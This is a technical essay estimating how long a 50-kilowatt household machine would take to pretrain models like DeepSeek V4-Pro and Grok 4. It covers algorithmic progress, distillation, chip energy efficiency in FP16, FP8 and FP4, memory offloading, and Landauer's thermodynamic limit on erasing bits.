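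Distillation can save a lot of computing. DistilBERT, a small language model that Epoch AI's review uses as an example, kept 97% of its teacher's capability with about 3% of the computing. But it needed the teacher, so the two models together took more computing than the teacher alone. A developer who trained a student on 50 kW would have shown that a household can copy a frontier model, but not that it can train one from scratch.

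V4-Pro learned from more than ten teacher models. DeepSeek trained all of them from its own base model, so their computing should count towards V4-Pro's total. The final model wrote answers, the teachers for each field supplied their probabilities for each token, and the training program moved the final model's probabilities towards theirs. The computing behind text written by other companies' models is harder to account for. DeepSeek filtered out some machine-written web pages, but filters miss some, so a developer who trains on recent web text gets some benefit from other companies' computing, even unintentionally.

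Distillation can't explain all the progress, however. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models and still found a central estimate of 6-fold a year. Their method can't identify every model trained on synthetic data, but it removes the clearest cases.

Whether an estimate should include borrowed computing depends on its purpose. If the aim is to find how little energy it takes to produce a capable model from human-made data, the total should include the teacher's energy. A regulator worried about who can build such models should assume that people will use whatever teachers they can get, which open-weight models, including V4-Pro, make easy.

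### Savings that may shrink with the run

Some improvements also save much more computing in large runs than in small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compared the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer needed 6.3 times less computing for the same accuracy at 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. If that trend continued to 10^23 FLOP, it would need more than 20,000 times less.

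Most of that saving came from the transformer and from a better balance between the size of the model and the amount of training text. Smaller refinements added little. If this is typical, part of the apparently steady flow of inventions is the growing benefit of a few old ones as companies scale up. A household developer would lose some of that benefit as better methods shrink the training run, so a rate of improvement measured on runs of 10^25 FLOP may not hold down to 10^23. Ho and colleagues assumed the same rate at every scale because they had too little data to test whether it varies.

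The 20,000-fold figure is an extrapolation over five orders of magnitude, though, because the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP. They also ignored improvements in data and post-training. Epoch AI points out in its review that models improved over the past year without much growth in training computing, which better data explains more easily than scale does. This claim is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's own estimate that training computing grows fivefold a year, but if the claim is right, at least some recent gains don't depend on larger runs.

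Discovering new methods may still take large computers. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a University of Chicago team's review, which found that the most important past advances needed a lot of computing to develop and test. A household run that starts with a finished recipe avoids this problem, but progress in recipes depends on companies with much more than 50 kW.

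### What test scores leave out

Benchmarks can make a model trained with little computing look closer to one trained with much more than it is, because developers tune their models to well-known tests and test questions leak into training data. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, CAISI found V4-Pro level with closed models that were two months old. On CAISI's own suite, the equivalent models were eight months old. This difference gives an idea of the size of the problem. If the computing needed for a given capability falls 10-fold a year, a six-month error in dating a model's capability changes the estimated saving by a factor of about 3.

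Small models also tend to lose knowledge before they lose reasoning ability. V4-Flash took only a quarter as much computing to pretrain as V4-Pro, yet it scored 94.8% in a high-school mathematics competition, against 95.2% for V4-Pro. On SimpleQA Verified, a test of factual recall, V4-Flash scored 34% and V4-Pro 58%. An index made up mostly of reasoning tests would show almost the whole saving in computing but little of the lost knowledge. Looking facts up makes this loss less serious in practice, but it doesn't make a small model equivalent to a larger one.

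Reasoning models also shift some of the computing from training to use. Without written reasoning, V4-Pro scored only 32% in the same mathematics competition. To reach 95%, it needed long chains of reasoning, which use more electricity for each answer. The 50 kW question covers only training, so it leaves out this extra electricity.

Epoch AI's review concludes that tuning to benchmarks should make people only slightly more sceptical of fast progress, because models carry over some of their skill to new tasks. CAISI's results fit that view, since V4-Pro did worse on the private tests but still matched the leading closed models of eight months earlier.

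### How much further could it fall?

None of these studies identifies a lower limit on the computing needed for training. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, has argued that software could improve by about 12 orders of magnitude before it reaches its limits, a figure it calls rough. An improvement of 3-fold a year from 2012 to 2023 comes to about 5 orders of magnitude, so the estimate goes far beyond anything researchers have observed.

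The estimate also can't apply directly to training a model like V4-Pro. Cutting 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP by 12 orders of magnitude leaves about 10^13, or six operations for each of the model's 1.6 trillion parameters. That is only enough to train on a single token with every parameter active. A model trained with so little computing would have to be much smaller and learn in a very different way. The estimate makes more sense as a guess at how much more capability developers could eventually get from a large amount of computing.

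A household run needs far less than that. A hundredfold improvement in methods would lower the near-frontier yardstick to about 6 × 10^10 FLOP/J. Grok 4's site achieved seven times that efficiency in 2025. The yardsticks in the following sections assume the methods of 2025 and 2026.

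## Fifty kilowatts of today's AI chips

Better chips can shorten a training run as much as better methods can. The Grok 4 estimate is based on Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022. Nvidia has since released Blackwell Ultra and begun shipping its successor, Rubin. Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs (tensor processing units), and Amazon's cloud business, AWS, designs Trainium. All of these are accelerators, chips that specialise in multiplying large grids of numbers, which is most of the work in training a language model.

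### Most of the gain comes from shorter numbers

The rates in the table are the makers' own figures. Nvidia published the rates for the H100 and Blackwell Ultra, and its newer specifications give those for Rubin. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) gives the rates for Google's training chip, and AWS's *Trainium3 Architecture* gives those for Amazon's.

| Chip | FP16 rate (10^15 FLOP/s) | FP8 rate | FP4 rate | Power (W) | Peak FLOP/J in FP16 | In FP8 | In FP4 |
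|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 0.99 | 2 | none | 700 | 1.4 × 10^12 | 2.9 × 10^12 | none |
| Blackwell Ultra | 2.5 | 5 | 15 | 1,400 | 1.8 × 10^12 | 3.6 × 10^12 | 1.1 × 10^13 |
| Rubin | 4 | 17.5 | 35 | 2,300 (reported) | 1.7 × 10^12 | 7.6 × 10^12 | 1.5 × 10^13 |
| TPU 8t | not given | not given | 12.6 | not given | | | |
| Trainium3 | 0.67 | 2.5 | 2.5 | not given | | | |

The Nvidia figures are dense rates, which count every multiplication. Nvidia also advertises sparse rates, up to twice as high, for calculations in which two of every four numbers are zero and the chip can skip them. Ordinary training doesn't produce that pattern. The FP16 rate for Blackwell Ultra is an inference. Nvidia gives 360 × 10^15 FLOP/s for a rack of 72 chips, which looks like a sparse rate because the FP8 figure beside it is twice the dense FP8 rate. Halving it and dividing by 72 gives a dense rate of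 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s per chip.

FP16 efficiency has improved little. Rubin does four times as much 16-bit arithmetic per second as the H100 but draws more than three times the power, so it does only about 23% more per joule. Blackwell Ultra is less efficient in FP16 than the original Blackwell. According to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*, the two chips have the same 8-bit and 16-bit rates, but Blackwell Ultra draws 200 watts more than the original, which drew up to 1,200 watts. Its only gains are faster 4-bit arithmetic and more memory.

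The gains are large in the shorter formats. Rubin's peak efficiency in FP4 is nearly 11 times the H100's in FP16. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) concludes that Rubin's peak FLOP/J is not strictly higher than Blackwell's, because the power per chip has risen so much. That is right for FP16. For FP4, however, the paper's Blackwell figure is about twice the one calculated from Nvidia's own numbers, and by those numbers Rubin is more efficient.

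Rubin's wattage is the least certain entry in the table. Tom's Hardware reported in *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* that Nvidia had raised it from 1.8 to 2.3 kW to allow faster clocks and memory. The same article gave a memory speed of 22.2 terabytes per second, but Nvidia's page now gives 19.2, so the company may have changed the power again too.

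Google and Amazon compare their chips only with their own earlier ones. Gupta and Mugazambi claim that Google's newer chips deliver up to twice the performance per watt of Ironwood, its previous TPU, and Amazon claims 40% better energy efficiency for Trainium3 than for previous generations. Neither claim can be converted into FLOP/J without a wattage. Trainium3 does arithmetic no faster in FP4 than in FP8, so using 4-bit numbers on that chip saves memory but not arithmetic time.

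### About 20 chips in the house

Nvidia says a 100 MW data centre can run 40,000 Rubin chips. That is 2,500 watts per chip, including its share of the data centre's other power use, so 50 kW would run 20 chips.

At 2.3 kW each, 20 chips would draw 46 kW and leave only 4 kW for processors, switches and cooling. The whole system fits within 50 kW only if the chips usually draw less than their maximum. At the 75% load that Epoch AI assumed for Grok 4, they would draw 34.5 kW and leave 15.5 kW for the other equipment.

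Nvidia also relies on evening out power use to fit in so many chips. Chips in training start and stop together, so their power use jumps up and down, and a data centre has to reserve enough supply for the peaks. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a report from a chip-design conference, describes energy storage in the rack that smooths these jumps and lowers peak power by 13% in language-model training. Nvidia expects this and other measures to allow up to 40% more chips on the same supply. A house would benefit too, since its circuit breaker trips on peak current, not the yearly average.

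The server seller 2CRSi gives a more cautious estimate in *NVIDIA Rubin vs Blackwell*, at about 24 kW for a server with eight Rubin chips. Two of these servers, with 16 chips, would use nearly the whole supply. 2CRSi puts Nvidia's standard 72-chip rack at 190 to 230 kW or more, so the household machine is about a quarter of one rack.

The count is similar for Blackwell Ultra. With Epoch AI's overhead factors for Grok 4 and the same 75% load, each chip needs about 2.6 kW, so 50 kW would run 19 of them.

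### Following the joules

Switching a modern transistor on or off takes 30 to 50 attojoules (1 attojoule is 10^-18 J), according to *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues, 2026). A multiply-add, which multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, takes thousands of these switching events, and each one also has to charge the wires between transistors. Mamaluy and colleagues estimate that one multiply-add uses 0.1 to 5 picojoules (1 picojoule, or pJ, is 10^-12 J) in the logic circuits alone, and that wires account for up to half of the energy a digital chip uses.

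According to data sheet figures for the whole chip, an H100 running at its peak FP16 rate uses 0.7 pJ per FLOP, or 1.4 pJ per multiply-add, and Rubin in FP4 uses 0.13 pJ per multiply-add. Grok 4's site used about 4.4 pJ per multiply-add, including idle time and cooling. Mamaluy and colleagues give 10 to 100 pJ per operation for complete systems, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. Their range may describe work that uses the chips less fully than training does.

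Fetching a number from memory takes far more energy than doing arithmetic on it. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) reports that fetching 64 bits from a separate memory chip takes 1,300 to 2,600 pJ, or 20 to 40 pJ per bit. At that rate, fetching a 16-bit number takes 325 to 650 pJ. If the chip used each number for only one multiply-add, fetching would take several hundred times as much energy as calculating.

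These figures are for a generation of circuits that manufacturers introduced in the late 2000s, and current accelerators must use much less energy. Rubin can move 19.2 terabytes, or 1.5 × 10^14 bits, per second between the processor and the memory stacks beside it. At 20 pJ per bit, that traffic alone would take about 3,100 watts, more than the reported power of the entire chip. Its memory must therefore use less than 15 pJ per bit, and probably much less, since the chip's other operations also need power.

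Training can keep the energy spent on fetching numbers low because it uses each number many times. When a chip multiplies two grids of 4,096 × 4,096 numbers, every number takes part in 4,096 multiply-adds. If the chip fetched each number only once, fetching would add 0.2 to 0.3 pJ per multiply-add, even at the older figures for energy per fetch. Much of an accelerator's design serves this reuse. Nvidia's arithmetic units work on small blocks of a grid at a time. In Blackwell Ultra, each group of four units has 256 kilobytes of memory next to it for intermediate results, and neighbouring groups can share the numbers they fetch.

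Faster arithmetic makes it more important to reuse data fetched from memory. Dividing a chip's peak arithmetic rate by its memory speed gives the number of operations it must do per byte fetched to keep its circuits busy. This is about 210 for Rubin in FP16, 1,800 for Rubin in FP4, and 1,900 for Google's TPU 8t in FP4. Large grid multiplications in pretraining can reach such numbers. Writing text one token at a time usually can't, because for every new token the chip has to read the model's active parameters and its stored notes on the preceding text. Texts generated at the same time can share each reading of the parameters, but as Patel and Singh point out, each text still has its own notes. Rollouts therefore keep the arithmetic circuits less busy than pretraining does, and the idle circuits still draw some power.

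The chips also exchange data to combine their corrections to the parameters and, in a mixture-of-experts model, to send tokens to the chips that hold the chosen experts. A 50 kW machine has an advantage here because its 20 chips fit in one rack, where copper links connect them directly. xAI's cluster for Grok 4 had about 200,000 chips, and Epoch AI's overhead factor implies that its switches, processors and other hardware used slightly more power than the AI chips.

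Mamaluy and colleagues estimate that cooling, power conversion and idle equipment add 10–50% to the power used by the computing hardware. Rubin's racks should be near the low end because they have no fans in their computing trays and take in cooling water at 45 °C. That is warmer than the air outside nearly any house, so a radiator could remove the heat without a refrigeration unit.

Chips in large training runs typically achieve 30–50% of their peak arithmetic speed, according to Epoch AI, because they spend time waiting for data. This share tends to fall when numbers are stored in fewer bits, because the arithmetic speeds up more than the rest of the work. DeepSeek trained V3 largely in FP8, an 8-bit format, and its chips averaged a third of their 16-bit peak, or about 17% of their 8-bit peak.

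### How to train in four bits

FP4 has 16 codes, which stand for 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives. The numbers in a language model cover a far wider range, so the computer has to store a scale along with the FP4 values.

A single scale for a whole grid works badly when a few numbers are far larger than the others. Suppose most of the numbers in a grid are below 0.012 but one is 1.2. To fit it, the scale must be 0.2 (because 6 × 0.2 = 1.2), and everything below 0.05, which is most of the grid, then rounds to zero. Such outliers are normal. Patel and Singh report that in models above about 7 billion parameters, some values passing between layers are often a hundred times larger than the rest.

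Nvidia's format, NVFP4, limits the damage by giving every block of 16 numbers its own 8-bit scale, so an outlier can spoil at most the 15 other numbers in its block. In a block whose largest number is 0.012, the scale is 0.002. The number 0.0067 becomes 3.35 steps and rounds to 3, which stands for 0.006. Another scale, in 32 bits, covers the whole grid. The scales raise storage from 4 bits per number to about 4.5, so NVFP4 takes up a little over half the memory of FP8. Nvidia says NVFP4's accuracy is often within about 1% of FP8's, but that claim is about running finished models, where errors can't build up over months of training.

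Training is more sensitive to rounding because each correction to a parameter is tiny. If the computer stored the parameter itself in FP4, nearly every correction would round to nothing. Training programs therefore keep a more precise copy of each parameter, apply the corrections to that copy, and make a new 4-bit version for the multiplications. The chip also adds up the products at higher precision. To reduce the rounding error further, the program can mix the numbers in a block before rounding, which spreads an outlier over its neighbours, and undo the mixing afterwards. It can also round up or down at random, so that 3.2 becomes 3 four times out of five and 4 the rest of the time, which makes the errors cancel on average.

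Published evidence on 4-bit pretraining comes from much smaller runs than V4-Pro's. In 2025, Nvidia researchers described training a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, mostly in NVFP4. Its prediction error stayed within 1% of an 8-bit run's for most of the training and ended about 1.5% higher, and the two models scored nearly the same on a general-knowledge test. By the rule of thumb, the 4-bit run took 7 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thirteenth of V4-Pro's pretraining. It shows that 4-bit training can remain stable over trillions of tokens, but Nvidia sells the chips that support NVFP4, and a model with 1.6 trillion parameters might behave differently.

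Some of the calculation also has to stay in longer formats. In Nvidia's run, this applied to roughly 15% of the layers that do most of the arithmetic. According to ServeTheHome's *Google’s TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), Google says that not all functions suit FP4 and that its TPU 8t has to handle a mixture of precisions.

On Rubin, such a mixture is expensive. Its FP4 rate is almost nine times its FP16 rate, so if 15% of the arithmetic stays in FP16, that part takes longer than the other 85%:

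1 / (0.85/35 + 0.15/4) ≈ 16

The average peak rate falls from 35 × 10^15 to about 16 × 10^15 FLOP/s, slightly less than Rubin's peak rate with everything in FP8. If the sensitive layers can run in FP8 instead, the average is about 30 × 10^15 FLOP/s.

### Finding room for 1.6 trillion parameters

During training, a machine has to store much more than the model. *MegaTrain* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives a minimum of 12 bytes per parameter: 2 for the parameter, 2 for its latest correction, and 8 for two running averages. The optimiser, the part of the training program that applies the corrections, uses these averages to decide how far to move each parameter. At 12 bytes each, V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion parameters would need about 19 terabytes.

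Each Rubin chip has 288 gigabytes of fast memory, so 20 of them have 5.8 terabytes, less than a third of what V4-Pro needs. The rest would have to go into the slower, cheaper memory of the ordinary processors beside them. Nvidia pairs every two Rubin chips with a Vera processor that can have up to 1.5 terabytes. Ten of these add 15 terabytes, for a total of nearly 21, which would hold the model and leave less than 2 terabytes for intermediate results. With only 16 chips and eight processors, the total would be 16.6 terabytes, which is too little unless the developer stored the running averages in 16 bits instead of 32. That would reduce the requirement to 13 terabytes.

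MegaTrain shows that a machine can train this way without slowing down too badly. The program keeps all 12 bytes per parameter in the ordinary processor's memory. It copies one layer of the model to the accelerator, does that layer's arithmetic for a large batch of text, deletes the layer from the accelerator and moves on to the next. To work out the corrections, it copies the layers back in reverse order and sends each layer's corrections out as soon as they are ready. The ordinary processor then updates the parameters.

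MegaTrain uses two buffers so that the accelerator doesn't spend much of its time waiting for data to be copied. While the chip works on the layer in one buffer, the program copies the next layer into the other. When Yuan and colleagues switched off this overlap, speed fell by 31%. The program also saves memory by storing intermediate results only every few layers and recalculating the ones between, which requires extra arithmetic.

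MegaTrain trained models of up to 120 billion parameters on a single H200 (an H100 with more memory) with 1.5 terabytes of ordinary memory. Yuan and colleagues give exact speeds for smaller models on a GH200, which combines an H100-class chip with a processor. The GH200 sustained 284 × 10^12 FLOP/s on a 7-billion-parameter model and 227 × 10^12 on a 43-billion-parameter model, or 29% and 23% of the chip's 16-bit peak. On a 14-billion-parameter model, MegaTrain was 1.84 times as fast as ZeRO-3 Offload, an established program that also uses the processor's memory. Models trained with MegaTrain answered mathematics problems as accurately as conventionally trained ones.

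MegaTrain's accuracy comparisons used fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a finished model a little further, here on about 276,000 mathematics problems. Pretraining uses the same operations but far more of them. At 250 × 10^12 FLOP/s, one chip would take about 1,200 years to pretrain V4-Pro. MegaTrain removes the memory limit on a small machine but doesn't reduce the energy needed for training.

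With 20 Rubin chips, the updates would be the slowest of the memory operations. For each update, the processors read 12 bytes per parameter and write back 10, about 35 terabytes in total. If Vera's memory were only as fast as the GH200's, at 512 gigabytes per second, ten processors would take about 7 seconds. In that time the accelerators could process up to 7 million tokens, so the developer would need batches at least that large to keep them busy. Frontier developers already use batches of tens of millions of tokens, so this shouldn't be an obstacle.

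### Both runs on the household machine

At 40% utilisation, the middle of Epoch AI's range, 50 kW of each Nvidia chip would take this long:

| Chips on 50 kW | Precision | Delivered FLOP/J | Years for V4-Pro's pretraining | Years for Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39 H100s | FP16 | 3.1 × 10^11 | 20 | 1,030 |
| 39 H100s | FP8 | 6.2 × 10^11 | 10 | 510 |
| 19 Blackwell Ultras | FP16 | 3.8 × 10^11 | 16 | 830 |
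| 19 Blackwell Ultras | FP8 | 7.6 × 10^11 | 8 | 420 |
| 19 Blackwell Ultras | FP4 | 2.3 × 10^12 | 2.7 | 140 |
| 20 Rubins | FP16 | 6.4 × 10^11 | 10 | 500 |
| 20 Rubins | FP8 | 2.8 × 10^12 | 2.2 | 110 |
| 20 Rubins | FP4 | 5.6 × 10^12 | 1.1 | 57 |

The H100 times in FP16 are longer than the 14 and 700 years calculated from Grok 4's site, because that calculation implied 57% utilisation.

In the best case, a household could pretrain V4-Pro in 13 months, with a delivered efficiency of 5.6 × 10^12 FLOP/J, just short of the near-frontier yardstick. The best case requires running every operation in FP4, which nobody does. With 15% of the arithmetic in FP16, the run takes 2.4 years, about as long as in FP8.

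Forty per cent of peak may also be too generous for short number formats. If Rubin reached only 17% of its 8-bit peak, as V3's chips did, V4-Pro would take about 5 years, or between 6 and 7 with 16 chips instead of 20. Sharma uses a single figure of 10^12 FLOP/J for the delivered efficiency of AI hardware in 2026, which gives about 6 years for V4-Pro and 320 for Grok 4. A fair estimate for pretraining V4-Pro on the newest chips is therefore two to six years, and post-training would add to that.

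Grok 4 remains out of reach. Even in the all-FP4 case, the machine falls short of the frontier yardstick by a factor of 57.

### When hardware alone would get there

The energy efficiency of leading AI chips improves by about 40% a year (Rahman, 2024, *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*). If this continues, the 700-fold gap between Grok 4's site and the frontier yardstick will close in 19.5 years (log 700 / log 1.4). If the computing needed for a given capability also falls 3-fold a year, the slowest of the rates measured for algorithmic progress, the combined gain is 4.2-fold a year and the gap will close in 4.6 years.

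Each figure depends on a different assumption. The first assumes that chip makers keep up their past pace until about 2045. According to Mamaluy and colleagues, the US Department of Energy is aiming for almost exactly that pace in its roadmap, which targets a 1,000-fold improvement in the energy efficiency of microelectronics over two decades, or 41% a year. The target doesn't show that this is achievable, though, and the physics of conventional transistors may end the trend sooner.

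The second figure depends mainly on algorithms, which at 3-fold a year would close the gap almost as soon without any better chips:

| Yearly improvement | Years to close the 700-fold gap from Grok 4's site | Years to close the 57-fold gap from Rubin in FP4 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips 5% (FP16 only, H100 to Rubin) | about 125 | about 80 |
| Chips 40% | 19.5 | 12 |
| Algorithms 3-fold, no better chips | 6 | 3.7 |
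| Algorithms 3-fold and chips 40% | 4.6 | 2.8 |

The first row is there because the 40% trend has not held for 16-bit arithmetic since the H100. Rahman measured efficiency in FP16, with the H100 near the top at 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP/J. If the trend had continued for the four years from the H100 to Rubin, a chip would now reach about 5.4 × 10^12 FLOP/J. Rubin reaches 1.7 × 10^12, an improvement of about 5% a year. In FP8, the improvement is about 28% a year. It exceeds the old trend, at about 52% a year, only if we compare the chips in their shortest formats, FP8 for the H100 and FP4 for Rubin.

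Nvidia's projection for training also fits the trend. The company expects that training a mixture-of-experts model with 10 trillion parameters will take a quarter as many Rubin chips as original Blackwells in the same time. Each Rubin draws nearly twice the power, so energy per run would fall by about half in the roughly two years between the two chips, an efficiency gain of around 45% a year. This is a seller's forecast rather than a measurement, and it probably assumes the short number formats in which Rubin is strongest.

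A saving from shorter numbers is as useful to a developer as one from better circuits, as long as the model learns equally well. But shorter numbers can provide only a few more years of progress. Going from 16 bits to 4 took two halvings, and only two more remain before each number is a single bit. After that, further gains have to come from using less energy per bit.

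## A digital machine at the thermodynamic minimum

Physics sets a minimum energy only for the bits that a computer erases. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, proposed this limit in 1961. Erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvins and ln 2 is about 0.693. At 300 K, the temperature of a warm room, the minimum is 2.87 × 10^-21 joules. At that temperature, kT is about 4.1 × 10^-21 joules, roughly the energy of one molecule's random thermal motion.

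A digital machine that used only this much energy to erase each bit would be nearly 80 million times as efficient as the site that trained Grok 4. Nobody knows how to build one, but the laws of physics leave room for that much improvement.

### Why erasing a bit releases heat

A box with a single gas molecule inside and a removable wall down the middle can store one bit. The bit is 0 when the molecule is on the left and 1 when it is on the right. Erasing the bit means setting it to 0 whatever it was before. To do this, an operator takes out the wall, which lets the molecule move through the whole box, and then slowly pushes a piston in from the right to the middle. The molecule always ends up on the left, and the operator puts the wall back.

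The molecule keeps hitting the piston, so pushing it takes work. One molecule in a volume V exerts a pressure of kT/V. Adding up the work as the volume shrinks by half gives:

work = kT ln(V / (V/2)) = kT ln 2

The box stays at the temperature of the room, so the molecule has no more energy at the end than it had at the start. All the work has gone into the room as heat.

A cleverer mechanism can't avoid releasing this heat. *Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) gives the general argument. Before the erasure, the memory is equally likely to be in either of two states, so its entropy is k ln 2. Afterwards only one state is possible, and the entropy is zero. By the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2. At temperature T, they must absorb at least kT ln 2 of heat to do so.

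Looking at the molecule first and moving it only if it is on the right doesn't avoid the need for erasure. The device that detects the molecule's position now holds a record of it, and that record must be erased before the device can be used again. In 1982, the physicist Charles Bennett used this reasoning to explain why Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that sorts fast molecules from slow ones, can't produce useful energy from nothing.

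The formula assumes the two sides are the same size. If the left side took up two-thirds of the box, the piston would do only about 0.41 kT of work, though setting the bit to 1 instead would take more than kT ln 2. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) describes an experiment with such an uneven memory, in which erasing took less than kT ln 2. Erasing a predictable bit also takes less work, because a bit that is nearly always 0 holds little information and erasing it reduces entropy very little.

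### What the experiments measured

For about 50 years nobody could test the principle, because the heat is far too small for a thermometer to measure. The first test used a bead in place of the gas molecule, and *A friendly guide to exorcising Maxwell's demon* (2025) explains it step by step. Bérut and two colleagues from that team later published a fuller account. They put a glass bead two micrometres across in water and created two traps side by side by switching a laser beam between two points 10,000 times a second. To erase the bit, they dimmed the laser to lower the barrier between the traps, moved the water so that its drag pushed the bead to one side, and then raised the barrier. They filmed the bead and calculated the heat from its path and the force on it.

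The longer each erasure took, the less heat it released. Extrapolating the results to an infinitely slow erasure gave 0.72 kT, close to the predicted 0.693 kT. But the bead sometimes escaped before the barrier was back up, and it ended on the correct side at most about 95% of the time, so the researchers averaged the heat over successful erasures only.

Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014), in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, avoided that correction. Their camera located a fluorescent particle every 10 milliseconds, and electrodes pushed it as though it were sitting in one of two wells, separated by a barrier of 13 kT, which was high enough to prevent escapes. Complete erasure took 0.71 ± 0.03 kT of work. In a control, they lowered and raised the barrier without pushing the particle to either side, so nothing was erased, and this took only 0.05 ± 0.03 kT. The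 control is the most persuasive evidence because it links the work to the loss of information and not to the handling of the particle. It also matters because, as Jun and colleagues note, some physicists and philosophers still dispute the theoretical arguments.

In both experiments, the heat varied from one erasure to the next. Some erasures released less than the minimum, which applies only to the average, and a few absorbed heat from the water.

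These figures cover only the particle. The 5-milliwatt laser that lit it in Jun and colleagues' experiment emitted about 3 × 10^19 times as much energy over a 15-second cycle. Other groups have tested the principle in different systems, including a single atom, according to the review *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019). *Charge discreteness and the energy efficiency of information erasure* (2026) proposes measuring how efficiently cells of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, erase bits at lower temperatures and with smaller stored charges.

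### Operations with no minimum

Landauer's limit doesn't apply to a reversible operation, which is one whose input can be worked out from its output, such as flipping a bit. An AND gate loses information because it outputs 0 for three of the four possible combinations of inputs, and nobody can work out from a 0 which combination produced it. A reversible operation can release much less heat than kT ln 2. *Landauer Bound in the Context of Minimal Physical Principles* reports a measurement of 0.01 kT of heat from a reversible operation on a bit with an energy of 30 kT. Circuits that avoid erasure could therefore use less energy than the minimum for ordinary digital machines.

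The limit also doesn't apply to slow analog motion. A digital memory has two lasting states, and erasing it means forcing it out of one of them. A pointer on a spring has only one resting position for any given pull. When the pull changes slowly, the pointer follows it and loses almost no energy, and no old state remains to erase.

### Why fast, reliable erasure costs more

The experiments approached the limit by erasing very slowly. For Bérut and colleagues' bead, the heat above the minimum was about 8 kT divided by the duration in seconds, so a 5-second erasure released about 2.3 kT in total, more than three times the minimum. *Dynamics of information erasure and extension of Landauer's bound to fast processes* (2021) explains that this extra heat depends on how the duration compares with the time the memory needs to settle. Electrons settle far faster than a bead in water, so an electronic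 memory could erase much faster with the same extra heat.

Less friction helps too. A 2021 paper, also called *Information and thermodynamics*, reports coming within 1% of the limit in a tenth of a second, using a tiny mechanical oscillator. But fast erasure heats a low-friction memory, much as quick strokes heat the air in a bicycle pump. *Adiabatic computing for optimal thermodynamic efficiency of information processing* (2023) finds that this heating raises the minimum by 44%, from kT ln 2 to kT. The heat also builds up over repeated erasures. *Reliability and operation cost of underdamped memories during cyclic erasures* (2023) reports that above a certain speed, the memory's temperature rose sharply and it stopped erasing reliably.

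Reliability needs a high barrier between the two states. In simulations of the bead experiment, a barrier of 8 kT gave about 94% correct erasures and one of 15 kT gave about 99%. A less reliable erasure takes less energy because it leaves some of the information in place. The theoretical minimum for an erasure that works 80% of the time is 0.19 kT. *Heat production and error probability relation in Landauer reset at effective temperature* (Neri and López-Suárez, 2016) measured heat and error rate together in a micromechanical device.

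A computer needs to be far more reliable than 99%. At 10 erased bits per operation, a run the size of Grok 4's involves 5 × 10^27 erasures. The chance that thermal motion carries a bit over a barrier of height E is roughly e^(-E/kT), so limiting the whole run to at most one expected error would require a barrier about 64 kT high. A machine that raised and lowered its barriers slowly could recover nearly all of that energy, but ordinary transistor circuits lose the energy they use to hold a bit each time they switch. A loss of 64 kT per erasure would be about 90 times kT ln 2.

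### How many bits does a FLOP erase?

At room temperature, one joule is enough to erase at most 3.5 × 10^20 bits. Converting this to FLOP/J requires knowing how many bits each operation erases, which depends on the machine's design.

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a self-described rough research note, assumes that each operation loses about 10 bits. An operation on 8-bit numbers turns two inputs into one output, which loses 8 bits, and Forethought adds a couple for intermediate steps. This gives about 3 × 10^19 FLOP/J. Tkachenko (2025), in *Thermodynamic cost of inference and learning in physical neural networks*, counts 16 bits per operation for 16-bit arithmetic, which gives 2.2 × 10^19 FLOP/J.

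Both counts treat an operation as a single step, but a real circuit does it with many gates, most of which lose information. Multiplying two FP16 numbers involves multiplying two 11-digit binary numbers, which takes 121 AND gates by long multiplication, one for each pair of digits. With random inputs, an AND gate loses about 1.2 bits, so these gates erase more than 140 bits before the circuit starts adding up the results. A count of 1,000 bits per operation allows for the additions and for copying numbers from gate to gate.

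| Bits erased per FLOP | Basis | FLOP/J | Grok 4 on 50 kW | V4-Pro's pretraining on 50 kW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Forethought, 8-bit numbers | 3.5 × 10^19 | 4.8 minutes | 6 seconds |
| 16 | Tkachenko, 16-bit numbers | 2.2 × 10^19 | 7.7 minutes | 9 seconds |
| 1,000 | Every gate erases separately (rough) | 3.5 × 10^17 | 8 hours | 9 minutes |
| 1.1 million | Most that fits the one-year budget for Grok 4 | 3.2 × 10^14 | 1 year | 7 days |

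The number of bits we assume each operation erases greatly affects the run time but not the conclusion. The machine would meet the frontier yardstick even if each operation erased a million bits.

*Photons = Tokens* (Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov, 2026) counts only 12 erased bits for each token a model writes, and concludes that current AI hardware is 10^19 to 10^20 times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit. Tkachenko's count for the same kind of work gives a gap of about 10^8. Both papers use the same physics, but *Photons = Tokens* leaves out the trillion or so bits that a digital machine erases while calculating each token, so its minimum describes a machine that erases nothing during the calculation.

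### Five minutes on 50 kilowatts

With 50 kW, a machine at the minimum could erase 1.7 × 10^25 bits a second. At 10 bits per operation, that is 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP/s, and the training of Grok 4 would take:

5 × 10^26 FLOP / (1.7 × 10^24 FLOP/s) ≈ 290 seconds

The machine would use 4 kWh in just under five minutes, which would cost about 73 cents at the average American residential price. xAI's site used about 310 million kWh. If the machine's run were spread over a year, it would need an average of less than half a watt.

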